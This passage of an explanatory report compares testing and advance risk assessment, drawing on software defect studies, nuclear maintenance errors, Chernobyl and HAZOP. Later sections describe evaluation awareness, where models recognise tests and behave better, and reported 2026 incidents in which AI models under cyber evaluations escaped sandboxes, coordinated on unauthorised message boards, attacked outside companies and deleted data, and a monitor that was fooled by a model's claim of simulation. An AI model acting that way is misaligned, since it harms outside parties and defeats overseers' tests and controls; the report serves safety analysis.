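Runeson and Andrews got a different result in 2003, when testers who could see the code found significantly more defects than people who only inspected it. Runeson, Andersson and colleagues later reviewed 12 studies in *What do we know about Defect Detection Methods?* (2006) and found that the results were often inconclusive.

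The studies agree much more about the benefit of combining methods. Roper, Wood and Miller (1997), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques*, repeated the comparison with 47 students and found that the three methods were about equally good alone but consistently much better together. Runeson and Andrews also found that inspectors and testers detected different defects. *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, a thesis from the University of California, Irvine, compared five techniques and found that most of the faults detected were caught by only one of them.

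A company can't find out what its tests miss by asking the testers. Basili and Selby asked the professionals what percentage of the faults they thought they had found. Code readers' estimates correlated fairly well with their results (0.79), but functional testers' estimates were unrelated to the percentage they had found. Testers of both types also overlooked about 30% of the faults visible in their own test output.

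### Why accident reports can't supply the number

Accident reports contain far more realistic cases than these experiments, but they are a biased sample. In the invented example, 11.6 hazards get past both methods with the assessment in the top row, and 21.1 with the one in the second row. Only those hazards can cause later accidents. An investigator studying the accidents would find that the assessors had missed the hazard every time, whichever assessment the plant used. The 15.4 hazards that only the better assessment caught would never appear in an accident report.

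Reports on accidents where nobody did an assessment, such as Flixborough, are biased toward overstating what one would have added. Investigators can usually name a calculation that would have revealed the danger, but they choose it after learning what failed. An engineer assessing the change beforehand would have had to pick it out from all the other calculations that might have mattered.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable after it has happened than it was at the time. The National Academies' *Post-Incident Retrospective Process Assessment*, a chapter on investigating chemical accidents, recommends looking at the safety analyses of similar plants. If those analyses identified the same chain of events, investigators can be more confident that the assessors should have foreseen it too. If none did, the accident may look obvious only in retrospect. The National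 Academies also warn of the opposite mistake, in which assessors underestimate the probability of an accident they foresaw because they expect every safeguard to work.

The Anacortes case partly passes this check. The refinery's team had recommended procedures for partly filled drums after the 1996 incident, so people there already knew that opening one was dangerous. This doesn't show that they would have realised the middle of the drum could stay hot for weeks.

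### What a company would have to record

Radiotherapy clinics come closer to having the right records, because they log many errors caught before treatment. A physicist reviews each patient's plan on paper, and other staff then make checks, some of which measure the radiation. *Development and validation of a checklist* cites a study in which physicists' checks caught 67% of 113 errors in treatment plans. It also cites Ford and colleagues, who found that physicists' reviews detected 63% of errors on their own and 97% when combined with other checks. By those figures, the other checks caught about 92% of the errors that the physicists missed (34 of every 37).

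That figure is probably too high because it couldn't include errors that nobody noticed. Ford's team used 4,407 incidents reported by staff at two clinics, according to *Computer automation for physics chart check should be adopted in clinic*. One contributor to that article argues that clinics should collect the results of every chart check, which would at least show how often a check found nothing.

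Clinics have also compared predictions with incidents. In *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes*, Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues (2022) had ten physicists review 46 high-risk failures from a professional body's list and decide which ones their clinic's checks covered. A committee also read accounts of 1,599 incidents reported at the clinic. A chemical company could compare its HAZOP records with its incident log in the same way.

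To calculate the share for its own changes, a company would have to record:

- every proposed change, including those that the screen passed as routine
- the hazards that the assessors named, written down before anyone ran the tests
- what the tests found, and whether the assessors had told the testers to look there
- any fault that appeared later, traced back to the change that caused it.

When assessors find a hazard, the company changes the design, so it still wouldn't learn whether the tests would have found that hazard. To find out, it could build the rejected design in a simulator or on a workshop bench and give it to testers who haven't seen the assessment. It could also plant known faults in copies of change proposals and in simulated equipment, as the signalling researchers did with their programs, and see which ones the assessors and testers find.

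The plant in the earlier example made 1,000 changes a year, 10 of them hazardous, so it would need ten years to collect 100 hazardous changes on its own. Even then, if the tests missed 27 of those and the assessors caught 15 of the 27, the measured share of missed hazards that the assessors caught would be 56%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 72%. Companies would get a more precise answer sooner by pooling their records, or by planting enough faults of the types their tests are likely to miss.

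## What a test afterwards cannot show

In the invented plant with 100 hazardous changes, the tests missed 19 of the 20 hazards that appeared only in rare events. More careful testers might have caught a few more. But even very good testing misses some hazards, because they appear too rarely or only in conditions that testers can't reproduce.

### Thirty thousand tests for 1 in 10,000

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of the occasions when it has to work, and each occasion is independent of the others. It gets through one test with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen *n* successes and no failures wants to know how large *p* could still be. By convention, the tester rules out any value of *p* that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies:

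(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, a tester needs about 30,000 tests without a failure (29,956 by the exact formula) to claim with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 occasions. If one test fails, the total rises to about 47,000, and that total applies only if the tester leaves the fault in place, because repairing it would create a different system.

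| Highest failure rate the tester wants to claim | Failure-free tests this takes | Time at one test a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 57 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

The last two rows match real requirements for nuclear protection systems, which shut a reactor down when something goes wrong. According to *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), the protection system for the British reactor Sizewell B had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. For a later design, the UK EPR, the limit was once in a billion.

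By the exact formula, one successful test rules out only failure rates above 95%. Engineers can conclude more than that about a relief valve that has opened once on a workshop bench, because they also know how springs and steel behave. A valve that opens correctly at one pressure will probably behave in much the same way under slightly different conditions, and engineers can test it under heavier loads than it will meet in service. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that engineers usually can't extend software test results in this way. Software fails on particular combinations of events that aren't obvious, rather than because a measurable stress has become too great, so a correct answer to one input is little evidence that the next will be correct. Software testers therefore depend much more on the number of tests.

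### A million years of testing

The figure often quoted for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out what it would take to demonstrate that a system has only a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so a tester with one copy could expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

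They then looked for ways around the problem. Testers might repair each fault as they find it, plot how fast the program improves, and extrapolate. In one set of experimental data, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. At that rate of improvement, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The later faults take so long to find because testers tend to meet the frequent ones first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

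A company could instead have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two would fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But the company would have to show that the failures were independent. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would almost never fail together. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal it. And in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

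Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a program is likely to keep working. If an observer knows nothing about it except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is:

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 faultless hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000.

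A change weakens the evidence further, because the old record may not apply to the new version. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the system. They see no way to become confident that it hasn't, except by running the repaired program for a long time. A company that tests once a minute and changes its software every week runs about 10,000 tests per version. Even if it has gone ten years without a failure, it can only claim that each version fails no more than about once in 3,400 tests. It can count the tests of earlier versions only if someone shows, through analysis rather than more testing, that the latest change couldn't have affected the behaviour those tests examined.

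### Valves that passed when cold

The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble real use. This is hard to arrange for a protective device, because its real use is in an emergency. A tester can check the pressure at which the narrower relief valve from the first example opens, and the valve will pass. That check doesn't show whether the valve can let out enough gas during a fire, and starting a fire at the plant to test this would be too dangerous.

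Even a routine difference between the test and normal operation can hide a fault. In September 1996, workers at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland fitted new motor-driven valves to the system that keeps one reactor's cooling water under pressure. They set and tested the valves during a maintenance shutdown, when the equipment was cold. On 8 October, with the reactor running and the valves hot, staff found that the valves didn't close tightly. The next day, staff had to close the valves manually from the electrical switchgear.

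*Systematic Analysis and Prevention of Human Originated Common Cause Failures* (Laakso, 2006) describes this case and three others like it at the same reactor. In the other three, workers had replaced or repaired the motor units that drive a set of valves. Each unit had a switch that cut off the motor if the valve became too hard to turn. The workers made their adjustments only while the units were cold, and when operators later tried to close the hot valves, the switches stopped the motors too soon.

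A cold test can still show that the motor has power, the wiring is correct and the valve moves. But it gives no assurance that the valve will work when hot, however often the test is repeated. Testing the backup valve cold doesn't help either if the same crew set it in the same way. In the earlier example of two emergency pumps, losing both was so unlikely because they failed independently of each other. When workers repeat a mistake on both sets of equipment, that assumption no longer holds, and all the equipment may pass its test and then fail in the same emergency.

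### Errors found after the restart

The Finnish researchers Laakso, Pyy and Reiman (1998) also tried to count how often mistakes remain after the checks that follow maintenance. For *Human Errors Related to Maintenance and Modifications*, they read about 4,400 fault and repair records from 1992 to 1994 for two identical reactors at the Olkiluoto plant. They picked out about 500 possible human errors and discussed the doubtful ones with the maintenance foremen. They included an error only if someone found it after the crew had returned its work permit to the control room, which marked the end of the maintenance job.

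This left 206 single errors and 14 cases in which people made the same error on parallel equipment. Of the single errors, 112 were mostly poor workmanship, such as breaking a part with too much force or leaving a bolt loose. Another 49 were omissions, 27 involved fitting or connecting something the wrong way round or in the wrong order, and 18 were wrong settings. About 60% affected instruments, controls or electrical equipment. Plant modifications caused half of the 14 repeated errors, more than any other kind of work.

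Most of the errors dated from refuelling shutdowns, when crews do much of the maintenance. For those, the researchers recorded when someone found the error:

| When someone found the error | Single errors (127) | Repeated errors (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reactor started up | 51% | 4 |
| During start-up | 10% | 1 |
| After start-up | 39% | 6 |

Staff discovered one of the repeated errors only when the reactor shut down automatically. Tests and preventive maintenance revealed only about 20% of the single errors. Staff noticed most of the rest through alarms and control-room displays, on plant rounds, or while working nearby.

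The study does not show that tests miss 80% of errors, because an operator may notice a fault before a planned test could find it. The study also leaves out every error that a crew caught before handing back its permit, and some of the errors that got through may never have been covered by a relevant test. Many of the recorded errors were trivial. *An analysis of maintenance failures at a nuclear power plant*, an article about the same records, describes the safety significance of the failures as generally small. The 14 repeated errors are more worrying. Eight were serious enough to stop equipment from doing its job, and six of those were in safety-related systems.

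Laakso's later report adds the records from Loviisa for 1995 to 1997, which contained 34 repeated errors. Alarms revealed ten of them and periodic tests only two. Staff found eight by chance, and nine appeared only when someone operated the equipment. Some of this equipment might have stood unused until an accident, so it was lucky if the error appeared on an ordinary day.

### Models that recognise a test

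Some systems can detect when they are being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and fully ran the pollution controls only under those conditions. The laboratories measured the exhaust correctly, but their results didn't apply to cars driven on the road.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately. An AI model can come to recognise tests without anyone intending it, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Some of the text that developers train models on describes how researchers test AI. Test scenarios can also look artificial, for example when an invented company has no history or the first file the model opens contains a password. Evaluators have seen models write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. If such a model then behaves better than it would in real use, the result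 is falsely reassuring. The result can also be falsely alarming, because a model that treats a scenario as fiction may do something it wouldn't do to a real customer.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 out of every 1,000 real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. If evaluators run 30,000 tests, the model will mistake only 1,500 of them for real work. On average it will do harm in 1.5 of those, but there is a 22% chance that it will do none. The evaluators would then use the rule of three to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, when the true rate is ten times that. If the model recognises 99% of tests, the chance that they see no harm rises to 74%. If it recognises all of them, no number of tests will reveal the problem.

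Evaluators can try to measure evaluation awareness by showing a model a mixture of real and staged conversations and asking which are tests, or by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Neither method is complete, since a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Researchers can also look for patterns of activity inside the model that go with recognising a test, suppress them, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A change would be a strong warning, but the lack of one wouldn't prove much, because the researchers might have suppressed the wrong pattern.

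Like the tests of the Finnish valves, a test of a model differs from real use in a way that affects the result. An engineer who realises that heat matters can heat the valve. It is harder for an evaluator to make a test indistinguishable from real work, because the most convincing version would give the model real accounts and customers, and the power to do real damage.

A changed model can also differ from the old one in ways that none of the existing tests cover. When programmers change ordinary software, they can often trace which other parts use the altered code and choose their regression tests accordingly. But training adjusts weights that the model uses for many tasks, and developers can't yet reliably trace what each adjustment will affect. They might retrain a model to write better software and unintentionally make it more willing to agree with a user's false beliefs. Tests that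 cover only programming and dangerous knowledge would not detect that change.

Tests can also miss the effects of new abilities, because people write tests for the systems they already have. OpenAI's existing evaluations, for instance, missed its more persistent model's attempts to escape the sandbox, and running those evaluations more often wouldn't have helped.

### Better tests, and what paper can't prove

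Supporters of testing can fairly reply that many of these failures reflect poor tests, not the limits of testing. For each of the 34 repeated errors at Loviisa, Laakso identified the main check that had failed to stop it. This was the inspection of the finished installation in 11 cases, a functional test after the work in ten, and a start-up test in five. He judged that an earlier check was impossible in only five cases. These judgements were made with hindsight, but they suggest that the plant could have caught most of the errors before they mattered.

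Laakso recommends testing important equipment at the temperatures and pressures it will meet in service, and monitoring its condition after major work. He also wants a test programme designed for each modification, instead of a standard periodic test at the end of the job. That requires someone to work out beforehand how the modified equipment could fail. The researchers attributed seven of the 14 cases of repeated errors at Olkiluoto to an inadequate review of the start-up test programme, the most common cause they found.

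Systems that have to act only rarely also need less testing time. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million-year test would take 16 days. Faster computers have since made it feasible to run very large numbers of simulated tests. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini accept this but say that testing is then limited by other factors, such as whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that marks the results can be trusted. They also deny having set a universal numerical limit on what testing can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

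Observation in use also adds evidence, often under more realistic conditions than any test. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, one year without a failure supports a claim of less than one failure per million hours. Supporting a claim of less than one per billion would take a thousand years without a failure, so monitoring can reveal a moderately dangerous fault but can't establish the reliability that airliners need. Evidence about protective devices accumulates even more slowly. A company with 500 relief valves, each of which has to open once in ten years, would need six years without a failure to claim that they fail less than 1% of the time.

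An advantage of monitoring AI models is that developers see them doing real work. Developers can also build tests from records of actual use, and these tests should contain fewer signs that they are staged. Monitoring still can't rule out harm that a model would cause only in a situation that hasn't yet arisen.

Supporters of testing are right that an assessment without a test can't show that these hazards are absent either. Assessors often rely on a good design method or an experienced team. Littlewood and Strigini calculate what someone with no other knowledge can infer from a record of success. After *n* successful projects and no failures, the chance that the next one will succeed is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Ten successes in a row would still leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure, far above 1 in a billion. A mathematical proof can do better, but it applies to a description of the system and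 its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

Littlewood and Strigini find that good test results and a good development record together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. In one of their examples, someone who wants to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a program will typically run for a million hours without failing must have believed this almost as firmly before the test.

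A system can be safe even if its reliability is unproven. Strigini (2025) notes that scheduled airlines are remarkably safe, even though nobody could demonstrate the required reliability figures in advance. Assessors can sometimes deal with a rare hazard without knowing how likely it is. If a calculation shows that the narrower relief valve couldn't release enough gas in a fire, the company can order a larger one without waiting for a fire or estimating how likely one is.

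## When the test is itself the dangerous activity

Companies can't always rely on a test, because the test may put the system into a state it would never enter in normal use. Testers may switch off safeguards that would interrupt the test, or push equipment towards its limits. If something then goes wrong, fewer protections remain to prevent an accident.

### The test at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded while staff were testing one of its safety features. The feature was meant to keep cooling pumps running after a power failure until diesel generators could take over. A turbine keeps spinning for a while after operators cut off its steam, and the designers wanted to use that rotation to generate electricity for the pumps. Thirty-one plant staff and emergency workers had died by September, according to the IAEA's *Summary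 Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986).

Tests at reactor 3 in 1982 showed that the voltage fell too early. Engineers modified the equipment and repeated the test in 1984 and 1985. For the April 1986 test, they planned to use a special regulator to hold the voltage up. A Soviet commission later found that the plant should have tested the feature before reactor 4 went into service in December 1983. The commission's report appears in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which corrects parts of what the IAEA published in 1986.

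In August 1986 the Soviet authorities told the IAEA that the safety section of the written test programme had been drafted "in a purely formal way". The section required the shift foreman's permission for every switching operation and told staff to follow the plant's usual instructions in an emergency. It also told the person in charge, an electrical engineer who didn't specialise in reactors, to notify the duty security officer. None of these instructions dealt with how the reactor might behave during the test.

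The Soviet authorities also said that the programme lacked the necessary approval. The later commission found that the regulations of the time didn't require the plant's managers to get approval from the reactor's designers or the regulator, though it thought such tests should require that approval. The plant had treated the test as purely electrical, although it changed the power supply to essential pumps and interfered with protection systems.

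An article in Nuclear Engineering International disputes that the preparation was poor. It concedes that the safety section "did look blank" but maintains that staff had taken all the necessary measures. The commission saw nothing wrong with the idea of the test, but it blamed the people who wrote the programme for not knowing how this type of reactor would behave under the conditions they had planned.

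Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators for switching off three protections. By 1992 the IAEA had a different view of all three.

| Protection | What staff did | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Shut it off on the afternoon of 25 April, as the test programme required and with the chief engineer's approval | None, in the IAEA's view |
| Automatic shutdown if both turbines stop | Blocked it at 00:43 on 26 April, as normal procedures required at low power | It wouldn't have helped, and might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
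| Automatic shutdown if the water in the steam drums falls too low | Failed to select the stricter of two limits, but left the other in force | None, in the IAEA's view |

The emergency cooling stayed off for about 11 hours because the grid controller in Kyiv asked the plant to postpone the test and the reactor kept running at half power. Although this didn't contribute to the accident, the IAEA took it as a sign that the plant treated the loss of a vital safety system too lightly.

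Shortly before half past midnight, the reactor's power dropped to about 30 megawatts of heat. The programme called for at least 700, but the operators could only bring the power back up to 200. They decided to go ahead with the test anyway. To keep the reactor running, they had withdrawn most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the chain reaction. By then the core held the equivalent of about eight rods, although the operating rules required an immediate shutdown at 15.

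The test started at 01:23:04. Thirty-six seconds later, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission couldn't establish. Each control rod had a graphite section attached below it. As the rods began to move down from their highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly strengthened the chain reaction there. The IAEA isn't certain what started the surge in power, but thinks the movement of the rods was probably decisive.

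Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered this defect in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants about it and said he would restrict how many rods they could withdraw completely, but the restriction never came. People apparently believed that the conditions in which the defect mattered would never occur.

A reviewer who knew about Ignalina could therefore have predicted the danger on paper. The IAEA judged that independent reviews of the design, and of changes to procedures, "would have gone a long way towards averting the accident". But a review of this one test might not have been enough. The commission thought the reactor might have survived a test at the planned 700 megawatts, though nobody had checked this, so a reviewer could have correctly approved the programme as written. To prevent the accident, the reviewer would also have had to set a minimum power and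 tell staff to stop if they couldn't maintain it. Before the accident, no rule at the plant forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts.

Cancelling the test wouldn't have made the reactor safe either. The commission pointed out that the reactor could have reached a similar state within about an hour of an automatic power reduction during ordinary operation. The plant would also still have had a backup power supply that nobody had shown to work.

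### Why the American rule covers tests

After Chernobyl, the NRC looked for lessons for American reactors. One item in its *Task CH1* addressed the risk that people can make mistakes while testing equipment. The risk of a test had not always been compared with the risk of testing less often or not at all, so NRC staff planned to look for tests that operators should modify, carry out less often or drop. The agency classed this as a licensing matter, not a safety issue, and in 2011 it stopped pursuing the item in its programme for unresolved safety questions.

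Paragraph (a)(4) of the maintenance rule requires an operator to assess the risk of each job beforehand. The NRC includes "surveillances", which are periodic checks of equipment, and "post-maintenance testing" among these jobs. A pump may be unable to respond to an emergency during a test, for example because mechanics have set the valves to send its water round a test loop. The pump is then out of service, just as it would be during a repair.

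In the earlier example of two emergency pumps, each with its own generator, suppose a test takes pump A out of service for four hours. If everything else is available, the test adds about 0.045 in a million to the probability of core damage. If generator B is already out for maintenance, the same test adds about 4.5 in a million. That is a hundred times as much, and the industry's guideline requires extra risk-management measures at that level. The mechanics follow the same procedure in both cases, so they can't tell from it when the test is dangerous.

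Testing too often can also make equipment less dependable. Suppose a standby pump develops a hidden fault once every 50,000 hours on average, and each test takes it out of service for four hours. If the tests are *T* hours apart, a fault goes unnoticed for half that time on average, so the share of time when the pump is unavailable is roughly:

*T* ÷ (2 × 50,000) + 4 ÷ *T*

With weekly tests, the pump is unavailable about 2.5% of the time, mostly because of the tests. With monthly tests, the figure falls to 1.3%, and with tests every three months it rises to 2.4%, mostly because of hidden faults. The calculation assumes that the tests introduce no faults. If mechanics leave a valve in the wrong position after 1 test in 100, and nobody notices until the next test, the pump is unavailable for about another 1% of the time, however often they test it.

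### AI models that reached real systems

A cyber evaluation measures whether an AI model can break into computers. Evaluators give the model a practice target and let it work as an agent, running programs and taking many steps without a person directing each one. They often switch off the safeguards that normally stop it from helping with an attack, to learn what it could do without them. The safety of people outside the test then depends heavily on the model's isolation from real systems. In July and August 2026, two developers and a government institute disclosed that models under such evaluations had reached such systems.

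The largest case took place at OpenAI in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models under evaluation got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They also accessed a customer of another company, Modal Labs, and an account on another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

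OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) puts the total at more than 70,000 messages and files, and reports that about 700 agents directly attacked Hugging Face over six days. People had previously thought that only one or two agents were involved. These findings come from an outside investigation based on six days of work at OpenAI's premises, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

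OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. An outside company had built the evaluations and mistakenly left the internet connection open. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* names that company as Irregular, an Israeli start-up.

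Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In every one, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. In one incident, the model mistook a real company with a similar name for its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data and deleted records. In another, the model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

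On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident in its own cyber testing. According to Anthropic, its model Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the testing. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Checking the connection beforehand would have confirmed that it worked as intended, so to identify the risk, a reviewer would have had to ask what the model might do with it and whether someone could stop it in time.

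### New conditions for running a test

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. It has since asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to rules that Anthropic also follows. By default, tests must run in a hardened sandbox without internet access, and testers must verify this before each evaluation. The only permitted outside connection is to the service that runs the model. If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic and the outside testers work out whether they can reliably detect and halt any run in which the model exceeds its permitted scope.

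Before the main evaluation, testers must also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape. Because this check is itself hazardous, Anthropic wants testers to keep the sandbox offline, supervise the model closely, and tell it to stop and report if it escapes. Ideally, they should also put the sandbox inside a second one.

Testers must also confirm that the task can be solved in principle, because a model given an impossible task often tries to work around it and may attack something outside the exercise. They must state which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase the limits as instructions. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access". The second sentence was false in the July incidents, and may have made the models less likely to treat the systems they found as real.

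During the run, an automated monitor has to follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the exercise if the model goes out of scope. When Anthropic checked its monitors against the earlier incidents, its new live monitors detected the behaviour reliably, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the activity as posing no real-world risk.

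OpenAI first paused research use of its most advanced models in any workload that could run code or use tools with internet access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It then set up a more limited and secure way of running code, and assessed each workload before letting it resume. When the company described these measures in August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting for their environments to be upgraded.

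If a monitor raises an alarm about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Both companies set their own conditions, so they can also relax them.

### What a review could have found

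A reviewer who assumed the sandbox was sealed would have found little wrong with these evaluations, since the practice targets were harmless and a model inside it couldn't attack anyone else. To find the danger, the reviewer would have had to ask how anyone knew the sandbox was sealed and what would happen if it wasn't.

In Anthropic's case, this would have been a short check. Before starting the model, someone could have tried to reach an outside address from inside the test environment, and the attempt would have succeeded. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In April the company had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, but it wrote afterwards that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside companies.

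Monitoring didn't make up for the missing check. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but mostly it only had automated reviewers look at a sample of transcripts afterwards. It didn't find the January incident until August. Finding it earlier might have prevented the harm that a similar misconfiguration caused again in later evaluations.

OpenAI's case is harder to judge because the company had put controls in place and the models got around them. Anthropic describes the flaw the models used to leave the sandbox as previously unknown, so a reviewer couldn't have named it in advance. The reviewer could still have assumed that some such flaw existed and asked for another barrier behind the first.

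OpenAI also had warnings. The behaviour behind the intrusion had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article about the company's technical report. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using an improvised message board. Axios reports that the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. By then, the company's own records showed a danger that might have seemed speculative in a review a few months before. Like the operators at Chernobyl, the staff had to decide during a test whether to continue under conditions nobody had planned for. A rule written in advance, such as the 30-minute limit OpenAI has since adopted, would have made it easier to stop.

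None of this shows that a reviewer would have predicted how the models behaved. Anthropic had seen milder forms of recklessness and biased reasoning in its models, but its checks before release gave no sign of anything this severe. It had never tried a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. It also misjudged the incidents at first, describing them in July as closer to operational failures and saying the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been inclined to explain away evidence that the internet was real.

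People who favour testing can therefore argue that only the tests revealed this behaviour, and that developers who had relied on reviews would have released the models without knowing about it. Anthropic has since built simulated versions of the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Without the original evaluations, Anthropic might not have thought to run this comparison.

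This is a good argument for running the evaluations, but not for running them with an open connection. If the sandbox had been sealed, the evaluators could still have watched the models try to get out, and no outside company would have lost data. The test would have been somewhat less realistic. Anthropic is cautious about its simulated results because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. Mythos 5 also stopped when researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, so a model can behave better or worse in a sealed test than it would outside. An evaluator who wants a more realistic test may have to expose other people to more risk, and has to decide how much before starting the model.

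## What an assessment beforehand misses

To decide how much risk a test may create, an evaluator has to predict what the model might do. Assessing a change beforehand requires a similar prediction, and people who prefer testing doubt that assessors are good at making it. Researchers have checked such predictions against later events, mostly at chemical plants and in software, and found that assessors miss many hazards and tend to miss some kinds much more than others.

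### One pipe in a HAZOP

According to Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment*, the chemical company ICI laid the basis for the HAZOP in 1963. A HAZOP team takes one section of the plant at a time and states what that section is supposed to do. Then it works through a fixed list of ways the section could depart from that purpose. For each one, the team looks for possible causes, works out the consequences and decides whether the existing protection is good enough. If it isn't, someone on the team is assigned to find a solution.

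For example, a pump might move methanol, a flammable liquid, from a road tanker through a pipe to a storage tank. Part of the team's record could look like this:

| Departure | Possible cause | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Someone left a valve shut | The pump overheats | Stop the pump automatically when the flow is low |
| Flow for too long | The level sensor sticks | The tank overflows | Add an overflow pipe back to the tanker |
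| Reverse flow | The pump stops with the valves open | Methanol drains back and out of a loose hose | Fit a valve that allows flow in one direction only |
| Wrong substance | The driver connects the wrong tanker | The liquids react in the tank | Take a sample before unloading |
| High pressure | The valve at the tank is shut | A joint leaks | Choose a pump too weak to overload the pipe |

The list makes the team consider reverse flow even if nobody expected it, but somebody still has to think of the causes. That can be difficult if the drawing leaves out a relevant fact. A flow diagram may show the pump and the tank side by side when the tank stands two floors higher, so that gravity would pull the methanol back down. Analysts at a real methanol plant in Denmark used forms that had no place for the height of equipment, and they overlooked the possibility that methanol could run back down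 a rising pipe and escape through the pump.

### About 200 hazards on paper, 20 more at start-up

*Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) follows the unit from design to start-up in November 1980. Grindsted Products, a chemical company, was building the small unit to separate methanol from another product, and Risø National Laboratory helped the company try several methods of analysis on the same design.

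The HAZOP took one day and covered seven vessels and other enclosed spaces. It led to 12 changes, about half of which the designers would have made later anyway. The team then used action error analysis, asking what would happen if the operator did each of the 15 steps in the operating procedure too early, too late, not at all or on the wrong equipment. This led to another 23 changes.

Taylor and colleagues found that the HAZOP had missed these problems mainly because nobody had written the operating procedures when it took place. A drawing of a valve doesn't show that the operator opens it in one step and could forget to close it before the next. The plant worked in batches, so its normal state kept changing, and the HAZOP team had no description of what was normal at each stage.

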